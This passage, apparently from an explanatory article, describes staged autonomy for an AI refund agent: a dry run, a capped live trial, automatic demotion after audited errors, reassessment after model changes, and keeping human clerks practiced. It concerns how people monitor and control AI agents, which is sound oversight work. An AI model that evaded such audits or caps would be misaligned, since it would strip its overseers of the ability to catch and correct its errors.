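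The refund could move through three stages. Like the rule, these figures are an illustration.

| Stage | What the agent may do | When it moves up | When it moves back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Propose refunds that the platform records but doesn't pay | After 120 checked proposals without an error | – |
| Live trial | Pay up to $40 per refund and $400 a day; a clerk audits every refund afterwards | After 120 audited refunds without an error | After two errors in a batch of 50 audited refunds |
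| Routine use | Pay up to $40 per refund and $4,000 a day; a clerk audits a random 1 in 10 | – | After two errors in a batch of 50 audited refunds |

The clerk who audits a refund should decide what was owed before seeing what the agent paid. The limit of two errors in 50 allows for an occasional mistake. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% would reach it in about 3% of batches of 50, while one with a rate of 10% would reach it in about 97%. At 100 refunds a day, auditing 1 in 10 fills a batch in five days, and the daily cap limits losses in the meantime.

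The demotion should happen automatically. If it requires a meeting, the agent keeps paying refunds until the meeting is held. Some errors should suspend the agent immediately, whatever its error rate. A payment to a stranger's account, for instance, suggests a fault that the earlier checks weren't designed to catch.

A good record also applies only to the system that produced it. Infosecurity Magazine recommends a new assessment after any material change to the model, instructions, tools or connected systems. In May, IMDA added advice on managing changes because small ones can have large effects. If the retailer switches to a newer model, the agent should return to the dry run, even if the new model scores higher on public tests.

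Demotion sends work back to people, so the company needs enough of them. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue to detect a backlog. The clerks also need to remember how to do the work. IMDA warns that staff can lose their skills when agents take over a task, which can threaten business continuity. To stay in practice, the retailer's clerks could decide a few refunds from scratch every week, which the blind audits already require.
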